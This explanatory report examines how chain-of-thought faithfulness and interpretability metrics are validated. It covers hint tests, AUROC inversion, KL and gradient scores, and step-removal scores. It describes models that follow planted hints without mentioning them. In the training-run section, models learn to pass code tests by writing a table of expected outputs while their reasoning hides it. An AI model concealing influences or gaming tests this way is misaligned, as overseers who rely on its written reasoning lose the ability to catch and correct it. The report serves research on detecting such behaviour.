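# Validating interpretability and faithfulness metrics against external ground truth

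## What does it mean to validate a metric of a model's internal behavior?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, and much of it now produces scores, which this report calls metrics. Some metrics measure how well a language model's written reasoning matches what the model computed, and others measure how well a map of its internal parts accounts for its behavior. Validating a metric means checking it against evidence from outside the metric, which is difficult because nobody has a list of correct answers to compare it with.

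In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) asked a language model whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. The model wrote a few numbered steps, reasoned that the coin would probably sink or get stuck, and answered no. They then added a sentence before the question saying, in effect, that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is yes. The model now wrote that mercury flows easily and would pull the coin along, and answered yes. The new answer is arguably better, since most coins float on mercury, but the new steps never mention the professor. Someone who read only those steps would think the model had reached its answer by weighing the physics.

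Such cases are common, but how common depends on the models and on how they are counted. In the three small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested first, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve models trained to reason at length and found that they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search and found the hint missing from both the reasoning and the answer in only 11.8% of 10,506 cases.

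### Faithfulness and plausibility

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Writing the steps often improves the answer, but the steps sometimes cannot explain it, even though they look like an explanation. The paper describes cases where the model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16 and later adds 13 without comment, so something other than the written steps must have supplied the 13.

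*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. The second coin explanation is plausible, but we can't resolve doubts about its faithfulness by reading it more closely.

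Their example is an invented system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they do better at their task, even though the highlights don't reflect what the model computed. An explanation can therefore help people without being faithful at all.

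Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The argument seems right for a large model in ordinary use. It is weaker when someone built the model to run a program they wrote, because that person knows how the model works. It is also weaker for narrow questions that people can answer, such as whether a text mentions a professor. The risk with such questions is that researchers will treat the answers as judgments of faithfulness.

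They also propose grading how faithful an explanation is, for a particular model and particular inputs, instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful. An explanation only approximates the model's computation, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ.

Faithfulness itself may be a matter of degree. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that models had written under a hint without mentioning it, attached them to the original question with the hint removed, and measured how the probability of the hinted answer changed. If x is the plain question, c the chain the model first wrote for it, c′ the chain it wrote under the hint, and p the probability of the hinted answer, the effect is the average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c). Under the professor hint, the effect was reliably different from zero for every model and task in their main experiment. So the words about flowing mercury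 may have helped to produce the "yes". On that reading the explanation is incomplete, because it reports a step that led to the answer but omits the hint that prompted the step. Zaman and Srivastava think it is a mistake to call this unfaithful. But Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to disclose the relevant causes, and an omitted cause is what matters to someone who reads chains of thought to catch hidden influences.

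### Three kinds of score

Chain-of-thought faithfulness metrics measure how far written reasoning reflects the computation behind an answer, for instance by checking whether the reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer. Circuit faithfulness scores rate a proposed mechanism by how well the model's output is preserved when researchers replace all signals outside it. Feature explanation scores rate a short description of an internal unit, usually by how well a person or another model can use it to predict when the unit will be active.

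A circuit is a small set of a network's components, and the connections among them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for some behavior. For example, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a published circuit of 963 connections for predicting which of two names should complete a sentence. "Faithfulness" has a slightly different meaning for circuits, because the score compares the circuit's outputs with the full network's. A circuit could produce the same outputs through a different mechanism, so a high score is evidence about the network's mechanism, not proof of it.

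A feature is a basic unit of what a network represents, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats it as a unit that can't be divided into simpler factors. Researchers use the word for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists, among others, single neurons, directions in the space of a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) and nodes in a circuit. Descriptions of features, like chains of thought, need testing because they can be plausible but wrong. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the common method of looking for a theme in the inputs that activate a unit most strongly yields plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

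### From property to criterion to metric

Each of these scores depends on a chain of inference from a property to a criterion to a metric. The property might be that the steps about flowing mercury reflect what produced the "yes". The criterion is an outside measurement that should go along with the property, and the metric is the score that researchers compare with the criterion. A study can measure how well the metric and criterion agree, but researchers have to argue that the criterion goes along with the property.

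We can't yet read the property directly from the model's computation. Anyone can print out every weight and activation of a model whose parameters are public, but the printout is billions of numbers, and no one has a general method for translating them into the concepts the question is about, such as professors and viscosity. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that no gold metric for chain-of-thought faithfulness exists and that the existing metrics are proxies.

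Each available criterion provides only a partial check. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to label another model's output, can search thousands of chains of thought for verbalization, the explicit mention of a factor that influenced the answer, but its labels are based only on the text. Human annotators read the same text more carefully. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) relies on expert labels, which conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that faithfulness should not be evaluated by human judgment.

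Intervention goes further, because researchers change something, such as the prompt, a reasoning step or an internal component, and record what happens. This can establish that a factor made a difference, but it reveals little about how. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways an unmentioned hint could flip a model's answer. The hint could provoke reasoning that the same model would otherwise reject as flawed, add a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, or act only at one point, early or late.

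Constructing a model with a known mechanism provides the most complete ground truth. Sharkey and colleagues describe how researchers can compile a simple program into a network's weights, so that they know the mechanism before applying any interpretability method. However, this complete knowledge is of an artificial model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the same worry about chain-of-thought benchmarks with supposedly known answers, whose labels stay tied to particular tasks and constructions.

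The hint test mixes two of these criteria. Young intervenes by running each question with and without the hint, and counts the hint as an influence only if the answer changes to the hinted option. A judge then decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Even the intervention involves some inference, because an answer that changed for an unrelated reason could still match the hint. With four options this would happen about a third of the time, and with a yes-or-no question like the one about the coin it would always happen. The count can be corrected for this over thousands of cases, but there is real doubt about whether the hint changed the answer in any single case.

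A proxy criterion gives only an indirect sign of the property, and the standard example is a judge's verdict on verbalization. A gold label is one that researchers trust more than the criterion they use it to check, because it comes from construction, intervention or careful annotation. Whether a label is gold therefore depends on the question. Zaman and Srivastava annotated 100 cases by hand to check their LLM judge, and those annotations are gold for whether a chain acknowledges the hint, but not for whether it is faithful.

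The metrics mostly do not agree with each other, so researchers cannot easily use agreement between them in place of an external criterion. Wang and colleagues compared their own score with six existing ones, on one model and one data set. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, was about 0.10 with scores that disturb the written text, 0.25 with a score that removes knowledge from the model's parameters, and 0.30 with one that traces circuits. They consider these weak correlations unsurprising because the scores probe different dimensions of faithfulness. That may be right, but a score that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations from the correlations alone.

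### Four questions about a score

Claims that a metric "works" tend to run together four questions:

1. Is the score repeatable?
2. Does it differ between groups?
3. Does it differ in the right direction?
4. Does it differ for the right reason?

A metric is repeatable if it gives similar results when the same thing is measured again with another random seed, a reworded prompt or a different rater. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls this reliability and distinguishes it from validity. For example, the number of words in a chain of thought is perfectly repeatable, but it measures length rather than faithfulness. Published faithfulness rates often fall short even on repeatability. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) used three automatic classifiers to look for acknowledged hints in the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The rates differed partly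 because the classifiers applied different standards for what counts as acknowledgment.

Researchers take two sets of chains of thought, one more faithful than the other by some criterion, and use a significance test to check whether their scores differ by more than chance would produce. The usual two-sided test gives the same result whichever set scores higher. Chains from two models differ in length, vocabulary and confidence as well as faithfulness, so with enough cases a metric sensitive to any of these will separate the models.

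The right direction has to come from the metric's definition, before anyone looks at the data. A highly significant difference can still point the wrong way, as Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found with one of their own scores. To measure direction case by case, researchers mostly use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is simpler than its name: the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a criterion marks four chains as faithful and five as unfaithful, and a metric that should be higher for faithful chains gives these scores:

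| Label | Scores |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.80 |
| Unfaithful | 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |

Pairing each of the 4 faithful chains with each of the 5 unfaithful ones gives 20 pairs. The faithful chain at 0.10 scores above none of the unfaithful ones, the chain at 0.30 above one, the chain at 0.45 above two and the chain at 0.80 above four. The faithful chain therefore scores higher in 7 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.35. A tie would count as half a pair. An AUROC of 1 means that every faithful chain outscores every unfaithful one, 0.5 is what random scores would give on average, and 0 means that every unfaithful chain outscores every faithful one.

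So at 0.35 the faithful chain gets the lower score in 65% of pairs. Reversing the scale gives an AUROC of 0.65, so the metric does carry some information about the labels, but in the opposite direction to the intended one. With nine chains this could easily be luck, since randomly shuffling the labels gives a value this low or lower about 28% of the time. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.349 for a faithfulness metric against human labels, with an uncertainty interval of 0.305 to 0.389, and luck is a poor explanation for that result. But an AUROC depends on the labels used, so a value below 0.5 can in principle come from a bad criterion as well as from a bad metric.

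A score can move in the right direction and still track something else that accompanies the property. *Machine Psychometrics* gives the example of a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, that measures politeness instead. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended property.

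The practical way to examine why a metric gives a particular score is to test rival explanations one at a time. Wang and colleagues compute their score by finding the features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. They delete those shared features from the direct-answer run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. A large fall could mean that the chain draws on the same concepts as the answer, or that deleting almost anything breaks the model. To test the second explanation, they deleted equally many other features, and then other features with the same combined magnitude, and the probability fell much less. But when they deleted the most strongly active features, whether shared or not, it fell about as much as it had for the shared ones. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation, but strength of activation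 may still account for part of the fall.

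## How can a metric be statistically significant and point the wrong way?

Jia and colleagues designed a family of metrics to measure faithfulness without needing a new hint test for every task, and they checked all of them on two models. They found that one metric pointed the wrong way, but it would have looked like a success if they had published only the significance tests.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

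Each case consists of a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. Reasoning is faithful if the information that decides the answer passes from the prompt through the chain to the answer, and unfaithful if some of that information bypasses the chain.

A faithful chain has to meet three conditions. It is sufficient if the chain alone determines the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once you know the chain. It is necessary if changing the chain would change the answer. Jia and colleagues require all three properties and call them logically independent. A chain written to justify a decision the model had already made can be sufficient without being necessary, and a necessary chain can still leave out part of the prompt that mattered.

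They measure sufficiency by entropy, the uncertainty in a probability distribution: H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), summed over the answers a. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain. With two answers, it is 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a 90–10 split and 0.69 for an even one. The probabilities come from a separate reference model, because using the model that wrote the chain would be circular.

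For the other two properties they first use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution r is from another distribution p:

D(p ‖ r) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / r(a)]

The KL divergence between p and r is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as r gives less probability to the answers that p favors. KL-DE (for "direct effect") is the divergence between the normal answer distribution and the one produced when a mask on attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, stops the answer from drawing on the prompt. KL-Nec (for "necessity") is the divergence between the normal distribution and the one produced when the mask stops the answer from drawing on the chain instead.

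The remaining metrics use gradients to measure how sensitive the model's loss on the answer is to a tiny change in the internal representation of each token (a word or piece of a word). Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity, and Grad-Nec is the chain's share.

| Metric | Property | Definition | More faithful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | Sufficiency | H(A given C), from a reference model | lower |
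| KL-DE | Completeness | D(p(A given P, C) ‖ p(A given C)) | lower |
| Grad-DE | Completeness | prompt gradients ÷ all gradients | lower |
| KL-Nec | Necessity | D(p(A given P, C) ‖ p(A given P)) | higher |
| Grad-Nec | Necessity | chain gradients ÷ all gradients | higher |

KL-DE and KL-Nec also come in versions that take their probabilities from the reference model, which makes seven metrics in all.

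The two gradient metrics are nearly redundant because they share a denominator. They add up to 1 minus the answer tokens' share of the total gradient, so when one falls the other usually rises. They may also depend on the chain's length. If the gradients sum to 2 over the prompt, 6 over the chain and 2 over the answer, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. With a chain twice as long and the same sensitivity per token, Grad-DE would drop to 0.125 and Grad-Nec would rise to 0.75, so the model would look more faithful only because its chain was longer.

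The masks block the answer's attention to the prompt, but the model has already drawn on the prompt while processing the chain. Its internal representations at the chain's positions can carry information that is missing from the words. As a result, KL-DE can be low even when no reader could find the hint in the text.

### The comparison of two models

To validate the metrics, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They added hints to the questions and kept only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) then judged whether each chain of thought explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence. They judged that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains did, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. If these judgments are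 accurate, Qwen3-8B is the more faithful model.

The definitions then predict how the metrics should come out. Qwen3-8B should have lower entropy, lower KL-DE and Grad-DE, and higher KL-Nec and Grad-Nec.

The models differed by a statistically significant amount on every metric. The difference was in the predicted direction for entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec, but in the opposite direction for KL-Nec, where removing the chain shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less than the other model's. The result for KL-DE is unclear. Jia and colleagues write that only the entropy and gradient metrics recovered the predicted direction, which implies that KL-DE did not, but they name only KL-Nec as inverted. They conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable on its own as a measure of direction.

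### Why the test cannot detect an inversion

The significance test was a two-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every case from one model with every case from the other. U is the number of pairs in which the first model's case scores higher, so U divided by the total number of pairs is the AUROC. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports the AUROC as "pairwise accuracy".

In the earlier example with nine chains, U was 7 out of 20 pairs, and counting from the unfaithful side gives 13. A two-sided test depends only on the distance from an even split of 10, and both numbers are 3 away.

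For larger samples of n₁ and n₂ cases without many ties, the test statistic is approximately

z = (AUROC − 0.5) / √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂)]

With 100 cases from each model, an AUROC of 0.65 gives z = 3.67 and an AUROC of 0.35 gives z = −3.67. The two-sided p-value is about 0.00025 for both. A one-sided test in the predicted direction distinguishes them, with p-values of about 0.0001 for the first and 0.9999 for the second. With 1,000 cases per model, even an AUROC of 0.526 or 0.474 is significant at the 5% level, so the claim that "all metrics significantly distinguish the models" is easy to satisfy.

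An obvious response to an AUROC of 0.35 is to reverse the scale, which is normal practice in medicine. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats a value below 0.5 as a mistake in the software settings. Its example is ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps. A low value signals heart failure, so the analyst has to select "smaller" as the positive direction. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data* goes further and measures a predictor's performance by the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC.

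Reversing the score makes sense for a measurement used only to predict. It doesn't work for KL-Nec, because the direction is part of what the score means. A reversed KL-Nec would be higher when removing the chain mattered less, so it wouldn't measure necessity, even though it might predict verbalization quite well.

### How a model can look less dependent on its reasoning

Some invented numbers show how KL-Nec could go wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and with the prompt and chain both available the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without the chain, the same model gives 0.8 and 0.2. Then

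KL-Nec = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

A second model also gives 0.9 and 0.1 with everything available, but without the chain it gives 0.4 and 0.6. Then

KL-Nec = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.730 − 0.179 = 0.55 nats

The second model's score is fifteen times higher, but the first model may have relied on its chain just as much when it had one. Its score is low because it could have answered without the chain. Similarly, someone who adds up a bill on paper gets the total from the paper, even if they could have done it in their head.

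Jia and colleagues make this point about the version of KL-Nec that uses a reference model. If the reference model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the score stays small even when the evaluated model used its chain. If the reference model relies heavily on any chain it is given, the score can be large even when the chain was only a rationalization. The same arithmetic applies when a model supplies its own probabilities. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* offers a similar explanation for its inverted score, which is based on removing reasoning steps.

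The hint test probably makes the problem worse, because the hint is in the prompt. A model that readily takes hints can copy the suggested answer with no chain at all, so masking the chain changes little. If that model also tends to write that it is going with the suggestion, it will have a high verbalization rate and a low KL-Nec, as Qwen3-8B did. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, the inversion can occur without any dishonesty in the chains.

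Both KL metrics also depend on how confident the model is. In the earlier example, if the masked answer stays at 0.8 and 0.2 but the full answer changes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence rises about fivefold, from 0.037 to 0.18 nats. In the extreme case where the full answer is certain, the divergence is −ln of the probability that the masked run gives to that answer. A probability of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats and 0.0001 gives 9.2. The masked run gives the answer almost no probability in either case, so it is unclear what the doubling means.

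Jia and colleagues encountered this problem with KL-DE on a model they trained to repair code. KL-DE varied strongly but non-monotonically with the entropy of the full answer, while Grad-DE changed much more smoothly over the same range. The researchers therefore made the gradient metrics their main measures and kept the KL metrics as a supplement for cases where a model's weights are unavailable.

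A different metric in later work also rises with entropy. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) maps which reasoning steps logically support which others, then measures how much of the model's dependence on its earlier steps falls outside that map. On mathematical and multi-step questions, this unfaithfulness score at the answer was consistently higher when the model was less certain. Models may actually rely on undisclosed material when they are unsure, or the score may partly measure uncertainty. The score did respond as intended when Liu and colleagues deliberately introduced hidden dependence, which is a more direct check than comparing two models.

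### Is the metric wrong, or the criterion?

Jia and colleagues blame the metric. The worked example supports them if necessity means that the model used its chain. But they define a chain as necessary if perturbing it changes the answer, and by that definition the first model's chain is less necessary. KL-Nec might then be correct about Qwen3-8B, and the mistake would be expecting it to agree with verbalization.

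Verbalization is most directly related to completeness. A chain that leaves out an influential hint lacks relevant information from the prompt, and Jia and colleagues use such a chain to illustrate incompleteness. The definition of necessity does not imply that a chain that mentions the hint should matter more to the answer than one that omits it.

Some evidence from Zaman and Srivastava suggests that chains of thought can acknowledge hints at nearly the same rate but differ in how much of the hints' effect they carry. They gave one kind of hint as metadata that stated the answer, and another as black squares marking the suggested option. In their smaller models, almost none of the chains acknowledged either kind, but the metadata hints mostly influenced the answer directly, while the black squares mostly worked through the chain.

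This defense of KL-Nec also weakens the evidence for the metrics that passed. If verbalization is the wrong criterion for necessity, then Grad-Nec's agreement with it doesn't support Grad-Nec, and the evidence for answer entropy as a measure of sufficiency is weaker too.

Two logically independent properties can still be correlated, as height and weight are. Models that report their influences openly may also tend to rely on their chains of thought, in which case verbalization would be an indirect but fair criterion for necessity. Someone would have to show this empirically across many models before using verbalization to validate KL-Nec.

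The result may also come from some other difference between the models, which have 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-8B was trained on the outputs of larger models, both with reasoning before the answer and without it. Training on direct answers could make its answers without a chain more like its answers with one, which would lower KL-Nec whatever the chains are like. But Qwen3-8B scored 62.0% on a subset of GPQA with reasoning and 39.3% without, so its reasoning still matters on questions without hints. The questions may also differ between the models, since each model's set includes only those where a hint changed its own answer.

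Comparing chains within each model would remove many of these differences, including size and training. The judges labeled individual chains, so researchers could test whether Qwen3-8B's verbalized chains have a higher KL-Nec than its silent ones, and do the same for the other model. Question difficulty could still confound the comparison, because harder questions might produce both longer chains and more silence.

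The comparison between models is also a weak test of whether a metric can detect verbalization. A perfect detector would give 1 to every verbalized chain and 0 to every other. A random Qwen3-8B chain would then score higher than a random DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B chain in 0.894 × 0.457 = 41% of pairs, lower in 0.106 × 0.543 = 6%, and the same in the rest. The detector's AUROC for separating the models would be only 0.68. A metric that separated them much better than that would have to be responding to something besides verbalization.

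The mismatch between verbalization and necessity seems the hardest of these explanations to dismiss, because it follows from the definitions alone. The others could also be true, and one pair of models is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

### Counting examples or counting models

The p-values in this comparison come from individual examples. They are good evidence that these two models differ on each metric for GPQA questions of this type. Jia and colleagues are testing a broader claim, that the metric ranks more faithful models above less faithful ones. Each model is a single data point for that claim, so their sample size is two.

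Pseudoreplication is counting repeated observations of one thing as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes it as having "one experimental unit, observed a million times." With twice as many questions, we would learn more about Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, but hardly anything more about whether KL-Nec works on other models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, makes the same point about ranking models. It warns that even with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

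Machine translation research already handles this differently. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) checks, for every pair of translation systems, whether the metric scores the same system higher as human raters do. A metric's accuracy is the share of pairs on which they agree. The metric and the raters can agree by luck when two systems are nearly equal in quality, so the paper also repeats the count without the pairs that the human scores cannot distinguish. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes a newer version that accounts for the statistical significance of both the metric's scores and the human scores. Under the original rule, each of the faithfulness metrics has an accuracy of either 100% or 0%, because it is tested on only one pair.

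A worthless metric would order that pair correctly half the time, because almost any score will differ between two models and one of them must come out higher. Suppose a good metric orders pairs of models correctly nine times out of ten. A correct ordering is then only 1.8 times as likely from a good metric as from a worthless one (0.9 versus 0.5). A wrong ordering is five times as likely from a worthless metric as from a good one (0.5 versus 0.1), provided the criterion is right. KL-Nec's failure is therefore stronger evidence than Grad-Nec's success, although neither is strong.

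More orderings would quickly reduce the chance that a worthless metric succeeds by luck. That chance is 1 in 16 for four independent orderings and 1 in 32, or about 3%, for five. Five models form ten pairs, but these pairs aren't independent. If the first model outranks the second and the second outranks the third, the first must outrank the third. Five fully separate pairs would take ten models. Testing many metrics also raises the chance that at least one succeeds by luck. If seven worthless metrics behaved independently, there would be a 20% chance that at least one got all five orderings right.

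### Orderings from training runs

Jia and colleagues went on to train models, which gave them further orderings among models that had started out the same. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They compared the standard method with four variants meant to discourage the shortcut from prompt to answer:

- The update mask blocks the answer's attention to the prompt while the model's parameters are being updated.
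- The gradient mask leaves that attention in place but stops training from reinforcing it.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the chain contribute directly to the parameter update.
- FACT disturbs the internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

In the first experiment, a small model did arithmetic with a professor's guess in the prompt, and the guess was right 75% of the time. Under standard training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four variants made it mention the guess much more often. They also lowered answer entropy and Grad-DE and raised Grad-Nec.

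In the second, models were rewarded for repairing faulty programs so that they passed visible tests, and learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. With standard training or the gradient mask, the chain of thought almost never revealed the table. With the other three training methods it often did, and those three also had the lowest Grad-DE. If Grad-DE were unrelated to disclosure, the same three of the five methods would score lowest by chance one time in ten. The pattern also held in a model three times as large.

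In the third experiment, models were trained on mathematics without hints and then tested with wrong hints. The standard and CoT Gradient models followed the hints about equally often. As training went on, the standard model became less likely to mention the hints, while the CoT Gradient model kept mentioning them. The entropy and gradient metrics separated the two models in the predicted direction.

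These results strengthen the case for the gradient metrics, since differences in size and original training cannot explain them. However, the runs are not an independent test, because FACT trains a model to be less sensitive to changes in the prompt's representation, and Grad-DE measures almost exactly that sensitivity. Grad-DE could fall as a direct result of this training, while verbalization rose for some other reason. The gradient mask provides some evidence against this explanation. It also targets the shortcut, but on the repair task it neither made the chains more open nor lowered Grad-DE to the level of the other three.

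The arithmetic experiment also included a check that does not rely on verbalization. Jia and colleagues changed the professor's number in either the prompt or the chain and measured how far each change shifted the answer. With standard training, the prompt increasingly dominated. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the chain had at least about as much influence as the prompt. FACT also improved on standard training, but less consistently. This check is closer to a test of necessity than the judges' labels, because it changes the chain and observes the answer. It still measures the shift with KL divergence, so the models' confidence may affect the result too.

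## Why do step-removal scores rate faithful reasoning as unfaithful?

A direct way to test whether a model uses its chain of thought is to damage the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut each chain short after every sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there before asking for the answer. They took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has settled on a conclusion.

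The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The better the model did on a task without the chain, the less often the chain changed its answer. Accuracy without the chain ranged from 28% on AQuA to 96% on the easiest science set. The only task that didn't fit this pattern was TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

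High accuracy with and without a chain explains part of this pattern. On the easiest set, the model was right 96% of the time either way, so both answers must have been right, and therefore identical, at least 92% of the time. The model would have shown little dependence on its chains there, however it used them.

Lanham and colleagues did not treat the tests as conclusive. They wrote that reasoning can be post-hoc and still faithful, and that not all unfaithful reasoning is post-hoc. Without ground truth, they could not tell how much to rely on each test.

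### Accuracy as a confounder

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler score: the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, the largest model gave the same answer both ways more often than the 13-billion-parameter model did. They concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully.

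*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on three families of open models. Some small models favored a particular letter whatever the question, so they often kept their answer for reasons unrelated to their reasoning. To correct for this, the paper divided each model's unfaithfulness score by how often the model picked the same letter after the options were shuffled. The corrected score rose with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), while the uncorrected score was almost unrelated to it (R² = 0.025).

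The correction probably creates some of that relationship. With four options, a model that always picks A keeps its answer every time and picks the same letter after every shuffle, so its corrected score is 1. A model that is always right also keeps its answer every time, but a random shuffle leaves the right option at the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 4, even if it relies on its chains completely.

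Bentham and colleagues also suggested that a capable model may hold the content of the steps in its parameters and be able to use it without writing it down. Accuracy would then be a confounder, a third factor that affects the score and may also be related to faithfulness. Testing this requires faithfulness labels for individual chains, because a comparison of whole models can't rule out that more accurate models really are less faithful.

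### Human labels for individual chains

*FaithCoT-Bench*, which Shen, Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, provides such labels. The team took 100 questions from each of AQuA, TruthfulQA and LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination), and added 78 difficult biomedical questions. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them.

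Two experts in language model reasoning labeled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for signs of post-hoc reasoning, such as arguing only for the chosen option, and for "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps don't really connect the question to the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step. The annotators first worked alone, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, then checked each other's labels and dropped any case they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But they reached this agreement after discussing their disagreements and dropping unresolved cases, so it is weak evidence of how consistently two people would label the same chains independently.

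Some of the labels are debatable. One chain traces the word "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it never stood for a phrase. The annotators marked the chain unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, though the text contains no clear reversal.

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors against the labels, and LLM judges did best. Answer Tracing, which tracks the probability of the answer as the chain unfolds, agreed with the annotators less than expected by chance (a score below zero) in seven of the eight combinations of open model and task. The random baseline also scored below zero in all eight, so the table can't establish inversion, although Answer Tracing's scores resemble an early sign of it.

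### One score, two groups of answers

The data released with the benchmark include a step-removal score for chains from the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. If a chain has T steps and ends in answer a, the score is

S = (1/T) Σ | P(a given all steps) − P(a given all steps except step i) |

with the sum running over the steps i. It is the average change in the answer's probability when one step is deleted, and higher scores are supposed to mean more faithful reasoning. The idea comes from Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, but here the later steps stay in place when an earlier one is removed. The release leaves out the code that computes the score. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, rebuilt it from the description, and their version correlated at 0.71 with the stored scores on 30 chains. They used the stored scores for their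 audit.

On 633 chains, the score had an AUROC of 0.349 in its intended direction. A second score, which measures how much the answer probabilities shift as each step is added, was also worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.374.

Angdembay and colleagues then ignored the reasoning in the chains and labeled a chain unfaithful whenever its final answer was wrong. This gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any of the metrics reached, even with the inverted ones reversed. It works because 69% of the chains that the annotators marked unfaithful (233 of 340 across all four models) end in wrong answers, but it requires the answer key, so it isn't a usable detector.

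This makes the 0.349 ambiguous. A score that was low for every correct answer, high for every wrong one, and otherwise unaffected by the reasoning would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.696 = 0.304 in the intended direction. The step-removal score could therefore look inverted merely because models depend less on their chains when they get the answer right.

To tell the two possibilities apart, Angdembay and colleagues analyzed chains with correct answers separately from chains with incorrect ones. The counts below are calculated from the group sizes and the shares of unfaithful chains that they report.

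| Answer | Faithful chains | Unfaithful chains | AUROC, intended direction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 289 | 74 | 0.333 | 0.264 to 0.408 |
| Incorrect | 123 | 147 | 0.470 | 0.402 to 0.538 |

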